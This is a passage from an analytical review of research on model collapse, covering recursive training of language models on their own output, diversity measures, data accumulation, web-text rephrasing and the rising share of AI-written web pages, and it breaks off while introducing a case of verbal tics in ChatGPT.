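The experiment applied the chain of retraining to three tasks, each giving the model more freedom than the last. The first was to summarise a news article in a sentence or so. The second was to complete the abstract of a scientific paper, given its title and first sentence. The third was to write a story of a few hundred words from a short prompt, using examples from a Reddit forum.

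The table gives their results as percentages, and higher values mean more variety. "Words" is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, in texts cut to the same length. The next two columns are distinct-3 and the complement of self-BLEU. For "Grammar", software parsed each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations, and the score is the average distance between trees. "Meaning" is the average distance between sentence embeddings.

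| Task | Author | Words | Distinct-3 | 1 − self-BLEU | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Human | 7.36 | 81.1 | 73.3 | 3.17 | 46.6 |
| | Generation 1 | 5.99 | 68.5 | 74.6 | 1.65 | 47.2 |
| | Generation 6 | 3.66 | 49.2 | 65.3 | 0.82 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Human | 3.09 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 4.52 | 40.4 |
| | Generation 1 | 2.06 | 48.3 | 64.2 | 3.80 | 39.4 |
| | Generation 6 | 1.69 | 29.5 | 57.5 | 4.10 | 37.1 |
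| Stories | Human | 2.23 | 70.6 | 67.0 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| | Generation 1 | 0.84 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| | Generation 6 | 0.61 | 38.6 | 60.3 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

Word variety fell in every task. Variety of meaning hardly changed, but Guo and colleagues noticed that the sentences no longer followed well from one another. Grammatical variety in stories fell by more than half between the first and sixth generations. In abstracts it rose and then fell, but still ended higher than in the first generation.

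Guo and colleagues conclude that the decline is greatest in story writing, the least constrained task. They reason that stories demand the most creativity, so the first model's stories are already much less varied than human ones, and later models train only on generated stories. The difference in input probably contributes too. Even late in the chain, a model summarising news is given a human-written article each time and can reuse its vocabulary, whereas a one-line story prompt supplies very few words. Open conversation resembles the story task because a short message allows many different replies, so by this argument it should be especially vulnerable.

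The table supports only part of that conclusion. Story vocabulary fell from 2.23 in the human-written stories to 0.84 in generation 1, but generation 1 was trained on human stories, so this drop is a gap between people and a small model, not an effect of recursive training. From generation 1 to generation 6, distinct-3 fell by 13% in stories, 28% in summaries and 39% in abstracts. Grammar was the only measure that declined most in the stories.

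The sampling settings also differed by task. Guo and colleagues combined a low temperature with top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. For stories, they set the temperature to 0.7 and $p$ to 0.9. For summaries, they used 0.3 and 0.1, settings that almost always select the single most likely token. The most constrained task thus had the settings that most reduced variety, and the experiment can't separate the two influences. For conversation, the results tentatively suggest that a small model may lose much of its vocabulary before it trains on any synthetic text, and that later generations mainly simplify its sentences.

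One of their examples does resemble the verbal tics that people dislike in chatbots. Human abstracts in this field often end with a link to code or data. After a few generations, the models were adding links excessively, and one abstract from the fifth generation contains five of them.

Guo and colleagues also tried two more realistic versions of the story chain. In one, a classifier removed the fifth of the synthetic stories that it rated least acceptable as English. This made the loss of variety significantly worse, because such filters rate ordinary sentences higher. In the other, each generation also trained on human stories that no earlier model had seen. These stories made up about a fifth of each training set, going by the researchers' description of the split, but slowed the decline only slightly.

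### Keeping the old data

In both of those experiments, the main runs discarded the old text at every step. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose regression theorem bounds the error when old data are kept, also compared keeping and replacing old data in language models. They pretrained models of 9 million to 126 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation wrote a new dataset as large as the first, which either replaced the old data or was added to it.

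The results below are for the smallest model, with the reported losses converted to perplexity on held-out stories. In the "growing" run, each dataset was entirely synthetic but as large as the accumulated pool would have been.

| Data and temperature | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulate, 1.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | not reported |
| Accumulate, 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | not reported |
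| Replace, growing, 1.0 | 6.2 | 8.8 | not reported |
| Replace, 1.0 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Replace, 0.3 | 6.2 | 337 | about 19,000 |

Keeping the old data prevented the damage, and the growing run shows that extra text alone does not explain why the accumulating models did well. The larger models followed the same pattern. The accumulating models improved on the first model, but by generation 4 they were also training on four times as much text. Testing whether the synthetic stories were any good would require comparing these models with one trained on four times as many original stories.

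A bigger problem for anyone interested in human language is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, at a kindergarten reading level. Most of the rare words and phrasings found in human writing were therefore missing from the data before the experiment began. The runs test whether a tiny model can retain the simple prose of a larger one. The published results include only average prediction error, with no measure of variety.

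By the eighth generation of the replacement runs, a model that had once written coherent stories produced the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Sampling at a temperature of 1 lets unlikely tokens into the data along with likely ones, and the next model learns the mistakes as if they were English. The text lost fidelity, but here too it didn't become bland and templated in the way the popular explanation describes.

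Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, compared several ways of using the data in three settings that included language models. In one method, a compromise between replacing and accumulating, all the old text stays in the pool, but each generation trains only on a fixed-size sample from it. If every generation adds the same amount of text, the human share of that sample is a half in the second generation and a tenth in the tenth. Kazdan and colleagues observed "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation" of the test loss. A developer whose pool of text grows faster than its computing budget is in roughly this position.

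Accumulation also gives less protection at the lower temperatures people use. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) trained an older type of network on a few public-domain novels and added the synthetic text to the originals in each generation. At a temperature of 1, the network's loss on other novels rose by about 0.0001 per generation. At 0.7 it rose by 0.0087, about ninety times faster. That adds only 0.035 over four generations, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues could easily have missed a rise that small in their low-temperature run. At the same rate, perplexity would more than double over a hundred generations.

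### Which part of the loop does the narrowing

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) fine-tuned a modern model, Qwen3-1.7B, on its own answers to 3,000 factual questions. They then had it answer the same questions again and repeated the process for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%.

The model became much more confident over four rounds of retraining. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, fell by 60% on the model's own answers, from 0.293 to 0.117. That is like choosing among about 1.12 equally likely tokens at each step instead of 1.34. Short factual answers leave little room for variety, so these results are better evidence of how retraining narrows a model's choices than of how it affects conversation.

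By their argument, such sharpening should not happen if a model trains on exact samples of its own output. Training on an example raises its probability and lowers the probability of others, but common answers already have probabilities that match how often they appear, so these changes cancel out on average. Random drift remains, as in the phrase counter, but something else must cause a steady narrowing within five rounds.

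Sumit and colleagues found two causes, both of them ordinary choices in fine-tuning:

- The model made two passes over each answer, which pulled it towards that particular answer instead of towards its whole range of possible answers.
- They sampled with top-p at 0.95. Whenever the favourite token already had a probability of at least 95%, the software chose it automatically. This happened at 73% of the steps in the first round and at 90% after five, so the narrowing fed itself.

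With a single pass per round, the model kept 79% of its entropy over the four rounds instead of 40%. With exact sampling but two passes per round, it kept 54%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the last. That run had only one random seed, but its result agrees with the argument and with the runs that made each change alone.

Given this result, much of the narrowing in the earlier experiments may come from how the experimenters generated and reused the text, rather than from the fact that a model wrote it. Shumailov and colleagues trained for five passes over text from beam search, and Guo and colleagues trained for five passes over text from low-temperature sampling. Both setups greatly limited randomness and repeated the same text heavily. Their results are real, and developers face the same problem because they too sample below full randomness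 and repeat their best data, but they can change these choices to reduce the harm.

### Eight meanings of collapse

By early 2025 researchers were drawing opposite conclusions from the same charts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse in use, sometimes several in a single paper:

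1. Error on real data rises catastrophically.
2. Error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone.
3. Error grows without limit over the generations.
4. The variety of the output shrinks towards zero.
5. Extra data no longer improves the model at the usual rate.
6. Whole categories of output vanish or blur into one another.
7. The tail of the real distribution disappears.
8. The model produces material that the real data would never contain.

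Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because they counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about Shumailov's language models. In the 2023 preprint, perplexity on real text first rose, then fell back to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the starting level. Perplexity therefore didn't grow without limit, and they argue that the tail didn't disappear either, so the result counts as collapse only because strange new text appeared. The claim about the tail is debatable, because if later models increasingly write text that was likely under the first model, they presumably write less that was unlikely but sensible.

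The definitions that matter most for conversation are shrinking variety, vanishing categories and the lost tail. A model could meet all three while its average error stays acceptable. It could also meet the second definition through a tiny rise in error and still be as pleasant to talk to as before. At the end of 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* noted that the field still had no general definition.

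Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many prominent experiments are unrealistic because they delete all the old data after each generation and train only on synthetic text. In practice, they point out, developers keep adding data, use more computing power and improve data quality. Meta's successive Llama models, for example, were trained on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens of text. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic scenarios avoidable under such conditions, though they also write that there are "very real threats to tails of the data distribution".

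*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence on whether models degrade even when their training dataset keeps growing and gains fresh human text at every stage. The researchers fine-tuned small Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models in six stages under these conditions. Performance still degraded as the human share of the data fell from 100% to 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and finally about 15%.

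The reply only partly succeeds. At each stage of Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues' experiment, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, so the human text from previous stages did not survive in its original form. The accumulating models of Gerstgrasser and colleagues are protected because they always have access to the originals. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues also trained their models for up to ten passes over the data per stage, far more than the two that sharpened Qwen3. Even so, they could not reliably observe collapse in fewer than six stages.

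Another reply is that the usual measures of success are too coarse to settle the matter. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that entropy, diversity and coverage of the tail can shrink while loss, perplexity and accuracy look stable or even improve. The Qwen3 experiment clearly fits this pattern, since accuracy held steady while entropy fell.

Schaeffer and colleagues limit their realistic conditions to pretraining, which they chose because mistakes there are so expensive. Their critique is based on trillions of accumulated web tokens, so it is weaker for post-training, which uses much smaller datasets and shapes most of a chatbot's conversational manner.

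### Remedies tried in small loops

*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, September 2026) reported on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that offered a way to contain model collapse. The method and headline figure are those of *ForTIFAI*, which had been public as a preprint for a year. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues noticed that a fine-tuned model assigns unusually high probability to text it generated. Their remedy, truncated cross-entropy, ignores any token to which the model already assigns a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. Training then concentrates on less predictable tokens, which are more likely to come from people or from the tail of the distribution.

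Models trained this way could take in more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. The tests covered knowledge of the training text, grammar, common sense and arithmetic, but didn't measure whether the writing stayed natural. The effect on narrowing may be modest. When Sumit and colleagues tried the same loss on Qwen3, the model kept 48% of its entropy over four rounds, compared with 40% with the ordinary loss. It kept 79% when they used the ordinary loss but made one pass over the answers instead of two.

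Benati and colleagues tested Dreaming Learning, a method in which the model also generates text at a raised temperature during ordinary training and learns from it, so that unlikely continuations keep some probability. In a toy system with ten possible symbols, this prevented the drift for 5,000 generations. It also kept the network trained on novels stable.

A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 was harder to protect. Benati and colleagues ran it through fifteen generations on Wikipedia text with a sampling temperature of 0.8. Perplexity reached about 1,960 with normal training and about 980 with dreaming, and even the lower figure is high enough to make a model of encyclopedia articles useless. Benati and colleagues acknowledge that dreaming slowed the decline in GPT-2 but didn't stop it. Dreaming also roughly doubles the computation needed to generate text at each step.

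Filtering is the remedy closest to normal practice, but the small experiments give reason for caution. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that a model can prevent collapse by discarding its low-confidence outputs. But when Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of Qwen3's answers, in a test with one random seed, overconfidence increased. The acceptability filter of Guo and colleagues also backfired. A filter can remove variety along with errors, because a model assigns low probability to both rare and faulty phrasing.

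Code should be an easier case, since people disagree less about what counts as good. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) ran four families of code models through five recursive rounds. Either an outside check or the model itself reviewed the code before it entered the training data. Every family ended below its starting score on two programming benchmarks. The review policy affected how far the scores fell, but no policy was consistently the best.

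Human text can also push a model too far the other way. In one of the Qwen3 runs, half of the answers in each round were the reference answers supplied with the questions. Over four rounds, the entropy of the model's own answers roughly tripled, and the model, which was calibrated at the start, became underconfident.

### The missing dialogue experiment

Summaries, encyclopedia articles, children's stories, trivia and code are all quite different from conversation. No published experiment appears to have trained a multi-turn dialogue model recursively over several generations, and none of these studies reports asking people whether text from later generations sounded natural. This is the largest gap in the evidence about conversation.

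The closest results come from single rounds of training with older chatbots. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) warns that naively training a chatbot on its own conversations gives poor results, because the training reinforces existing failures and a mistake can make the whole dialogue absurd. The proposed chatbot therefore estimates how satisfied the user is, asks for feedback when the conversation seems to be going badly, and keeps its new training examples largely free of its own mistakes.

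*Overprotective Training Environments Fall Short at Testing Time* (2021) suggests that training on synthetic dialogue could instead improve conversation, at least for one round. A dialogue model normally learns to continue conversations in which a person wrote every earlier turn. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier turns, including their flaws, and it starts to repeat itself. The paper proposes replacing some of the human dialogues with dialogues between two bots, so that the model encounters such flaws in training.

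Newer work resembles assistant training more closely but measures other things. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), each new model starts from the same base model and trains on all the checked answers collected so far, with new examples aimed at the current model's weaknesses. The paper defines collapse as worse held-out performance, so a model that scored better but sounded more mechanical would count as a success. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) is about generating varied expert conversations as training data, and does not train successive models on earlier models' output. It argues that ordinary generation rarely produces the difficult situations where synthetic data would be most useful, such as escalating disclosures or long unresolved confusion.

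It isn't clear what would happen if each model were trained on dialogue from the previous one. Conversations would keep adding new human language if real people wrote the user's side, much as news articles do when models summarize them, but not if a model wrote both sides. In that case, an odd turn can also disrupt the turns that follow. A convincing test would run both versions with the same sampling settings and ask raters to compare the model's turns with human ones without knowing which generation of model they were rating.

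### From a small chain to a frontier model

Released models differ from their predecessors in size, data, training methods and default instructions at the same time. In a laboratory chain, the researcher can change one of these and keep the rest fixed. In the Qwen3 runs, the same model answering the same questions either narrowed or did not, depending on the sampling and the number of passes. Such experiments can show that recursive training causes narrowing under stated conditions, and whether each condition increases or reduces it.

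These experiments don't show how large the effect is in other settings. After four generations, the tiny GPT-2 of Gerstgrasser and colleagues had a perplexity between 5.7 and 337, depending only on the sampling temperature and whether the old data was kept or replaced. There is no clear reason to apply any one value in that range to a commercial chatbot. Model size adds to the uncertainty. Guo and colleagues expect other language models to lose diversity as well, but they tested only OPT-350M.

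A generation in these experiments also differs from a product release. The laboratory models mostly answer the same prompts as their predecessors and train on the output of a single earlier model. A developer can change the prompts, buy new human writing and mix the output of several models between releases. To apply the results to released products, one would need to know how much original human text stays in the mix, how the developer samples and filters the synthetic text, how often the model sees each example, and how many generations of model-written text are already in the data.

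## Larger models trained on mixtures of human and synthetic text

Synthetic text gets into pretraining data by accident, through web crawls, and on purpose. The text added on purpose now amounts to trillions of tokens, and in several openly documented models it probably exceeds the text included by accident.

### Model-written pages on the web

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, whose archive is a common source of pretraining text. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the researchers counted pages scoring 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI writing or editing. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of all pages met that threshold,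 as did 35% of those published since the release of ChatGPT.

Open Pangram is a language model trained to recognise statistical differences between human and AI writing. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written. At that rate, false alarms would account for about one of the ten percentage points in July 2026. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Since people wrote most of the pages, the detectors would often agree by chance. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

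The 35% figure is less reliable. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, so it is based on at most about 1,500 pages. Dated pages are also not a random sample of the web.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that 24% of pages across the whole web in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or revised, a much higher share than Pew found. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for false alarms and for AI text that the detectors missed. The correction for missed text probably explains part of the gap, and their exclusion of pages with fewer than 500 characters may also contribute. Pew's restriction to English does not explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others.

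AI text is most common on sites that few important sites link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages in the least connected of six tiers, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The share was 11.6% in the most central tier, a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. Developers filter what they crawl, so the share in their training data could differ from the share on the web. Favouring well-known sites would lower it, while favouring clean, well-organised prose might raise it, because chatbots write that way.

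The overall share is also rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 compared with 4.6 in the two years before. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports data from Graphite, a marketing agency, showing that the AI share of new articles reached 48% in the second year after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. The overall share can still rise after that, because if half of all new pages are AI-written, the share across old and new pages together keeps climbing towards a half.

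Developers also keep the old web pages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a dataset built from 110 Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2013, most of them older than ChatGPT. In terms of accidental exposure to synthetic text, pretraining therefore resembles the chains of models that keep their human data much more than those that replace it.

Human writing may be changing too. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on recent web pages as in 2023, and that the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. These counts mix human and AI pages, so they don't show that people have adopted the habits. Speech is better evidence. Yakura and colleagues reported in 2024 that words ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve", had become more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release, although some speakers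 may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT drafted. If people pick up model phrasing, a developer who removed every AI-written page would still collect some of that phrasing. The standard for naturalness would also shift, because competent human speakers would use those phrases.

The Pew counts are also weak evidence against steady compounding. A set of words typical of AI, including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", appeared 25.7 times per 10,000 words in early 2024 and 26.0 times in 2026, while em dashes rose from 5.3 to 11.2. If each generation of models simply exaggerated the habits of the last, both should have kept growing. Newer models seem instead to have partly different habits.

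### How developers rephrase the web

Most deliberate synthetic pretraining text now comes from rephrasing, which works like this:

1. A classifier scores crawled pages, and the developer chooses which ones to rewrite.
2. Software puts the text of a page into a prompt with an instruction, for example to rewrite it in the style of Wikipedia or turn it into questions and answers.
3. A model that has already been through post-training, often a small one, writes the new version. The same page can go through several prompts and come out in several styles.
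4. After some filtering, the new version goes into the training set. The original page often stays in as well.

NVIDIA applied five such prompts to pages of medium-high quality and got 2.1 trillion new tokens.

Rephrasing differs from the free sampling studied in most of the mathematical work because a human page fixes the subject of each text. Without a source page, a model can return to the same subject repeatedly. In an example from *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on training data, Anthropic's model Claude was asked for short stories about a historic event and wrote three out of four about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. With a Wikipedia article in the prompt, a model writes about whatever the article covers and gets the facts right. Using many different pages therefore produces text on many subjects, including rare ones that a model would almost never choose by itself.

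But rephrasing a human-written page does not preserve its wording. If a model is told to rewrite a rambling blog post in clear, well-structured English, the result no longer rambles and reads like a chatbot's writing. In the small experiments by Guo and colleagues, the models that summarised news started from a human-written article every time, and their vocabulary still shrank. Rephrasing therefore preserves rare topics better than rare phrasings, and in conversation phrasing matters at least as much as topic.

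Some rephrased text is very uniform. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small models turn web pages into mathematical word problems and examined 10,000 outputs from each. A Qwen3 model began 7,619 of its outputs with the same label, "Problem:", while SmolLM2, a model of the same size, produced 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen3's. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text did better on benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to what they call template collapse, in which a generator is so consistent that models have little left to learn from its text. Developers who care only about benchmark scores therefore already have a reason to avoid the most repetitive synthetic data.

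### How much synthetic text goes in

Several reports on open models give figures for their training data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the largest publicly documented synthetic-data efforts. *KORMo* (2025), about a Korean and English model, lists each dataset separately, while *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) give only combined shares. Pleias trained *Baguettotron*, a small model, entirely on synthetic text.

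| Source | Training tokens | Disclosed synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | 17 trillion, drawn from a mixture of 20 trillion | Over 8 trillion tokens made for the project, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text |
| *KORMo* | 3.5 trillion | 1 trillion tokens of rephrased web text from one NVIDIA dataset, plus smaller sets |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | About 20 trillion | Filtered and synthetic web text together make up 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second |
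| *Motif 3* | 12.5 trillion | About 70% comes from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, which is part human and part synthetic |
| Pleias | 0.2 trillion | All of it |

If all the synthetic text made for Trinity Large went into its 20-trillion-token mixture, it made up about 40%. A single synthetic dataset from NVIDIA makes up 29% of KORMo's mixture. Both figures are far above 1%, which can be enough to cause collapse according to the theory of strong model collapse.

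Less detail is available about the best-known commercial models. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper on synthetic pretraining, the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 report substantial use of rephrasing or real gains from it. Microsoft instead trained its Phi models on textbook-style material that larger models wrote from scratch. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports that Phi-4's developers argue such text especially helps reasoning but acknowledge weaker factual grounding.

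The disclosures are detailed enough to trace one case of recursive training, which happened across three companies without anyone planning it. Niklaus and colleagues list Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, among the models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. NVIDIA then used a Qwen3 model to rephrase web pages for a public dataset, and Motif 3 trained on that dataset. So Motif 3 learned partly from the output of a model that had learned partly from model-written text.

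Training on human pages and rephrased versions of them is still very different from the closed loops of the small experiments. Human pages are used at every step, both as originals and as the source of each rewrite, and the models that write the text come from different developers. Rephrasing also gives developers new tokens when they would otherwise repeat old ones. In the Qwen3 experiment by Sumit and colleagues, repeated passes over the same answers were one of the two causes of narrowing.

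### What happens after one round

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* is the largest controlled comparison, with more than 1,000 models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten as polished prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbook chapters written around keywords or outlines. Each training set was 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic. The researchers measured how well the models predicted held-out human text from a wide range of sources.

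Training only on rephrased text was no better than training on ordinary web text. But in the larger runs, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained only on web text. Training only on synthetic textbook chapters was notably worse than training on web text. With a third of the data from textbooks, a one-billion-parameter model overtook the web-only model after about 20 billion tokens, but with two-thirds it stayed behind. In a finer search, the best share was about 30% for rephrased text and, in small runs, often below 5% for textbooks. These results fit the distinction between rewriting a human page and writing from little more than a topic.

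These results fit less well with the permanent error floor in *Strong Model Collapse*. When the researchers extended their fitted curves to unlimited data and model size, almost every mixture had a lower floor than web text alone. One likely reason is that the theorem assumes perfectly representative human data, while the web text here was an unfiltered crawl full of junk, which rewriting cleans up. Vocabulary alone can't explain the benefit, because word frequencies in the raw crawl were closer to those in the test texts than word frequencies in the synthetic data were. The floors are extrapolations, however, and the fitted curves suggest that larger models tolerate a high synthetic share less well.

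The study's only measure of variety was the spread of words in the datasets, which was slightly narrower in the synthetic ones than in the crawl. It didn't measure the variety of the trained models' output, included no human ratings of that output, and covered only one round of training.

*BeyondWeb* extends the comparison to models with eight billion parameters. It comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and also prepared the data for Trinity Large, so the company has a commercial interest in good results. A model trained on 40% synthetic text from the company and 60% web text averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for a model trained on web text alone. It reached the web-only model's final score after 23 billion tokens instead of 180 billion.

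That comparison favors rephrasing, because the company rephrased pages from a better selection of the web than it used for the baseline. In a smaller, fairer test, one-billion-parameter models were trained on 10 billion tokens of good web text, followed by either the same text again or a rephrased version. Rephrasing helped, at least on these benchmarks, where the models scored 49.2% with the rephrased version and 45.5% with the repeated text.

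Another of the company's tests resembles a single round of the Wikipedia experiment by Shumailov and colleagues. Half of the training data was human text and half was Llama-3.1-8B's continuations of ordinary web pages. The resulting model had a benchmark score of 46.2%, the same as a model trained only on human text. *BeyondWeb* notes that Llama had been trained on far more text than the models in the test and could pass on some of that knowledge. Raising the score above that level took considerable care in rephrasing.

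Niklaus and colleagues, at Hugging Face and two research institutions, tested whether the human-written half of the mixture is necessary. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on the best dataset of ordinary web text averaged 13.77. All the scores are low because the models are small.

| Style of the rephrased text | Synthetic only | Half synthetic, half web |
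|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Every style did better with web text mixed in, although the difference for mathematical problems is too small to mean much. Niklaus and colleagues say web text restores linguistic diversity that the generator can't reproduce. This is plausible, but their evidence is benchmark scores and the variety of the synthetic data. They did not measure how varied the trained models' own writing was.

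The same doubt applies to fully synthetic training. *SYNTH*, the announcement of the dataset behind Baguettotron, says that the model leads its size class on major benchmarks. Pleias built the dataset from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. When Niklaus and colleagues trained their own model on each of eight datasets, SYNTH ranked second to last, with a score of 10.03. The tests differ a lot, since Pleias designed its model to write out its reasoning. Neither test measures how naturally a model converses.

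The source of the text may hardly affect scores in a later stage of training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes three runs that each continued the pretraining of an eight-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of human web text, rephrased text or both. The average scores were 44.0% with human text, 44.1% with rephrased text and 43.9% with both. The developers chose the human text because it did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics.

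### Why a better score may not mean better conversation

None of these comparisons tested models in conversation. For the multiple-choice questions in *BeyondWeb*, the software counted whichever listed option the model rated most probable as its answer, so the model didn't write anything. Those scores therefore don't measure conversational habits, such as opening every reply with the same phrase.

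The share of synthetic text that looks best also seems to depend on how models are tested. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found the best share of rephrased text to be about 30% when testing models on human prose, while Niklaus and colleagues found it to be between 60% and 80% using benchmarks. The studies also differ in their prompts and web data, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it makes sense that text in the form of questions, tables and worked problems would help most on tests in the same form. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking data that matches the benchmark format for data that is better in general.

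Their detailed results support the same conclusion. Compared with the best web text, text rewritten as tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by nearly 19 points. But it lowered the score from 9.25 to 7.66 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The structured styles also lowered scores on PIQA, a test of practical common sense. HellaSwag is perhaps the benchmark nearest to guessing what a person would naturally say next, though it is still a poor stand-in for dialogue.

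*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes how this could produce the pattern that users complain about. Developers use a benchmark to find a model's weakness, generate data to fix it, and end up fitting the model to that benchmark's type and format. The essay gives this as the reason some models look great on benchmarks but "fail the vibe checks". The argument is based on experience, not an experiment. If it is right, the damage comes from what developers choose to generate, and it could appear after a single round.

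Casual conversation is scarce in pretraining data even without synthetic text. *BeyondWeb* used GPT-4o to label 10,000 web documents and found that only 2.7% were conversational. DatologyAI then raised the share of existing conversational text, such as customer support exchanges and forum answers, from under 4% to 10%, 20% and 50%. Average benchmark accuracy rose from 43.2% to 43.5%, 44.0% and 44.1%, respectively. The paper reports only these benchmark scores, not whether the models became better at conversation.

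Current methods of choosing training data may disfavour small talk. *BeyondWeb* finds that summarising web pages gives nearly the same benefit as a set of model-written textbooks, and concludes that synthetic data helps partly because it packs more information into each token. Much of natural conversation carries little information per token, such as a "hm, really?" that keeps the other person talking. *Nemotron 3 Nano* mentions "daily conversations" alongside advertisements as examples of uninformative documents that had wrongly received high quality scores, although those were machine-translated pages, so the complaint may be partly about their quality. Still, a pipeline that favours dense, instructive prose would make a base model write more like a reference book, whether a person or a model wrote that prose.

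### Comparing text from before and after ChatGPT

A more direct test of accidental exposure is to train models on web crawls from different years. A 2024 test of this kind using FineWeb, an open dataset of web text, found that phrases typical of ChatGPT had become more common in the newer crawls, but small models trained on those crawls did not get worse benchmark scores. That was reassuring at the time, but exposure was still light. In Pew's data, 3.8% of .com pages showed signs of AI writing in the first half of 2024, compared with 9.4% in 2026. Benchmark scores were again the only outcome measured.

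*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares news text from base models trained before 2023 with text from newer models trained up to 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The newer models used a narrower range of words and grammar, while human news writing stayed stable over time. Synthetic text on the web could explain the narrowing, but so could instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. All the newer models had gone through it, and the older ones had not. The paper attributes the narrowing to instruction tuning, but its comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of newer training text.

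To separate them, a researcher would train the same model twice, once on text from a 2021 crawl and once on an equal amount from a 2026 crawl, with the same filters. Both versions would need identical post-training before raters compared their replies in real dialogues, because people rarely talk to a base model. A third version, trained on the 2026 crawl without the pages that a detector flags as AI-written, would help distinguish the effect of AI text from other changes to the web over those five years.

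## How a style passes from one model to the next

Web pages mix the writing of many models and people, so a chatbot's habit is hard to trace to its source. A developer can look more closely because it has its own training data and knows which answers it rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare public account of a developer tracing a verbal habit that grew over several versions of a commercial chatbot.

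### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

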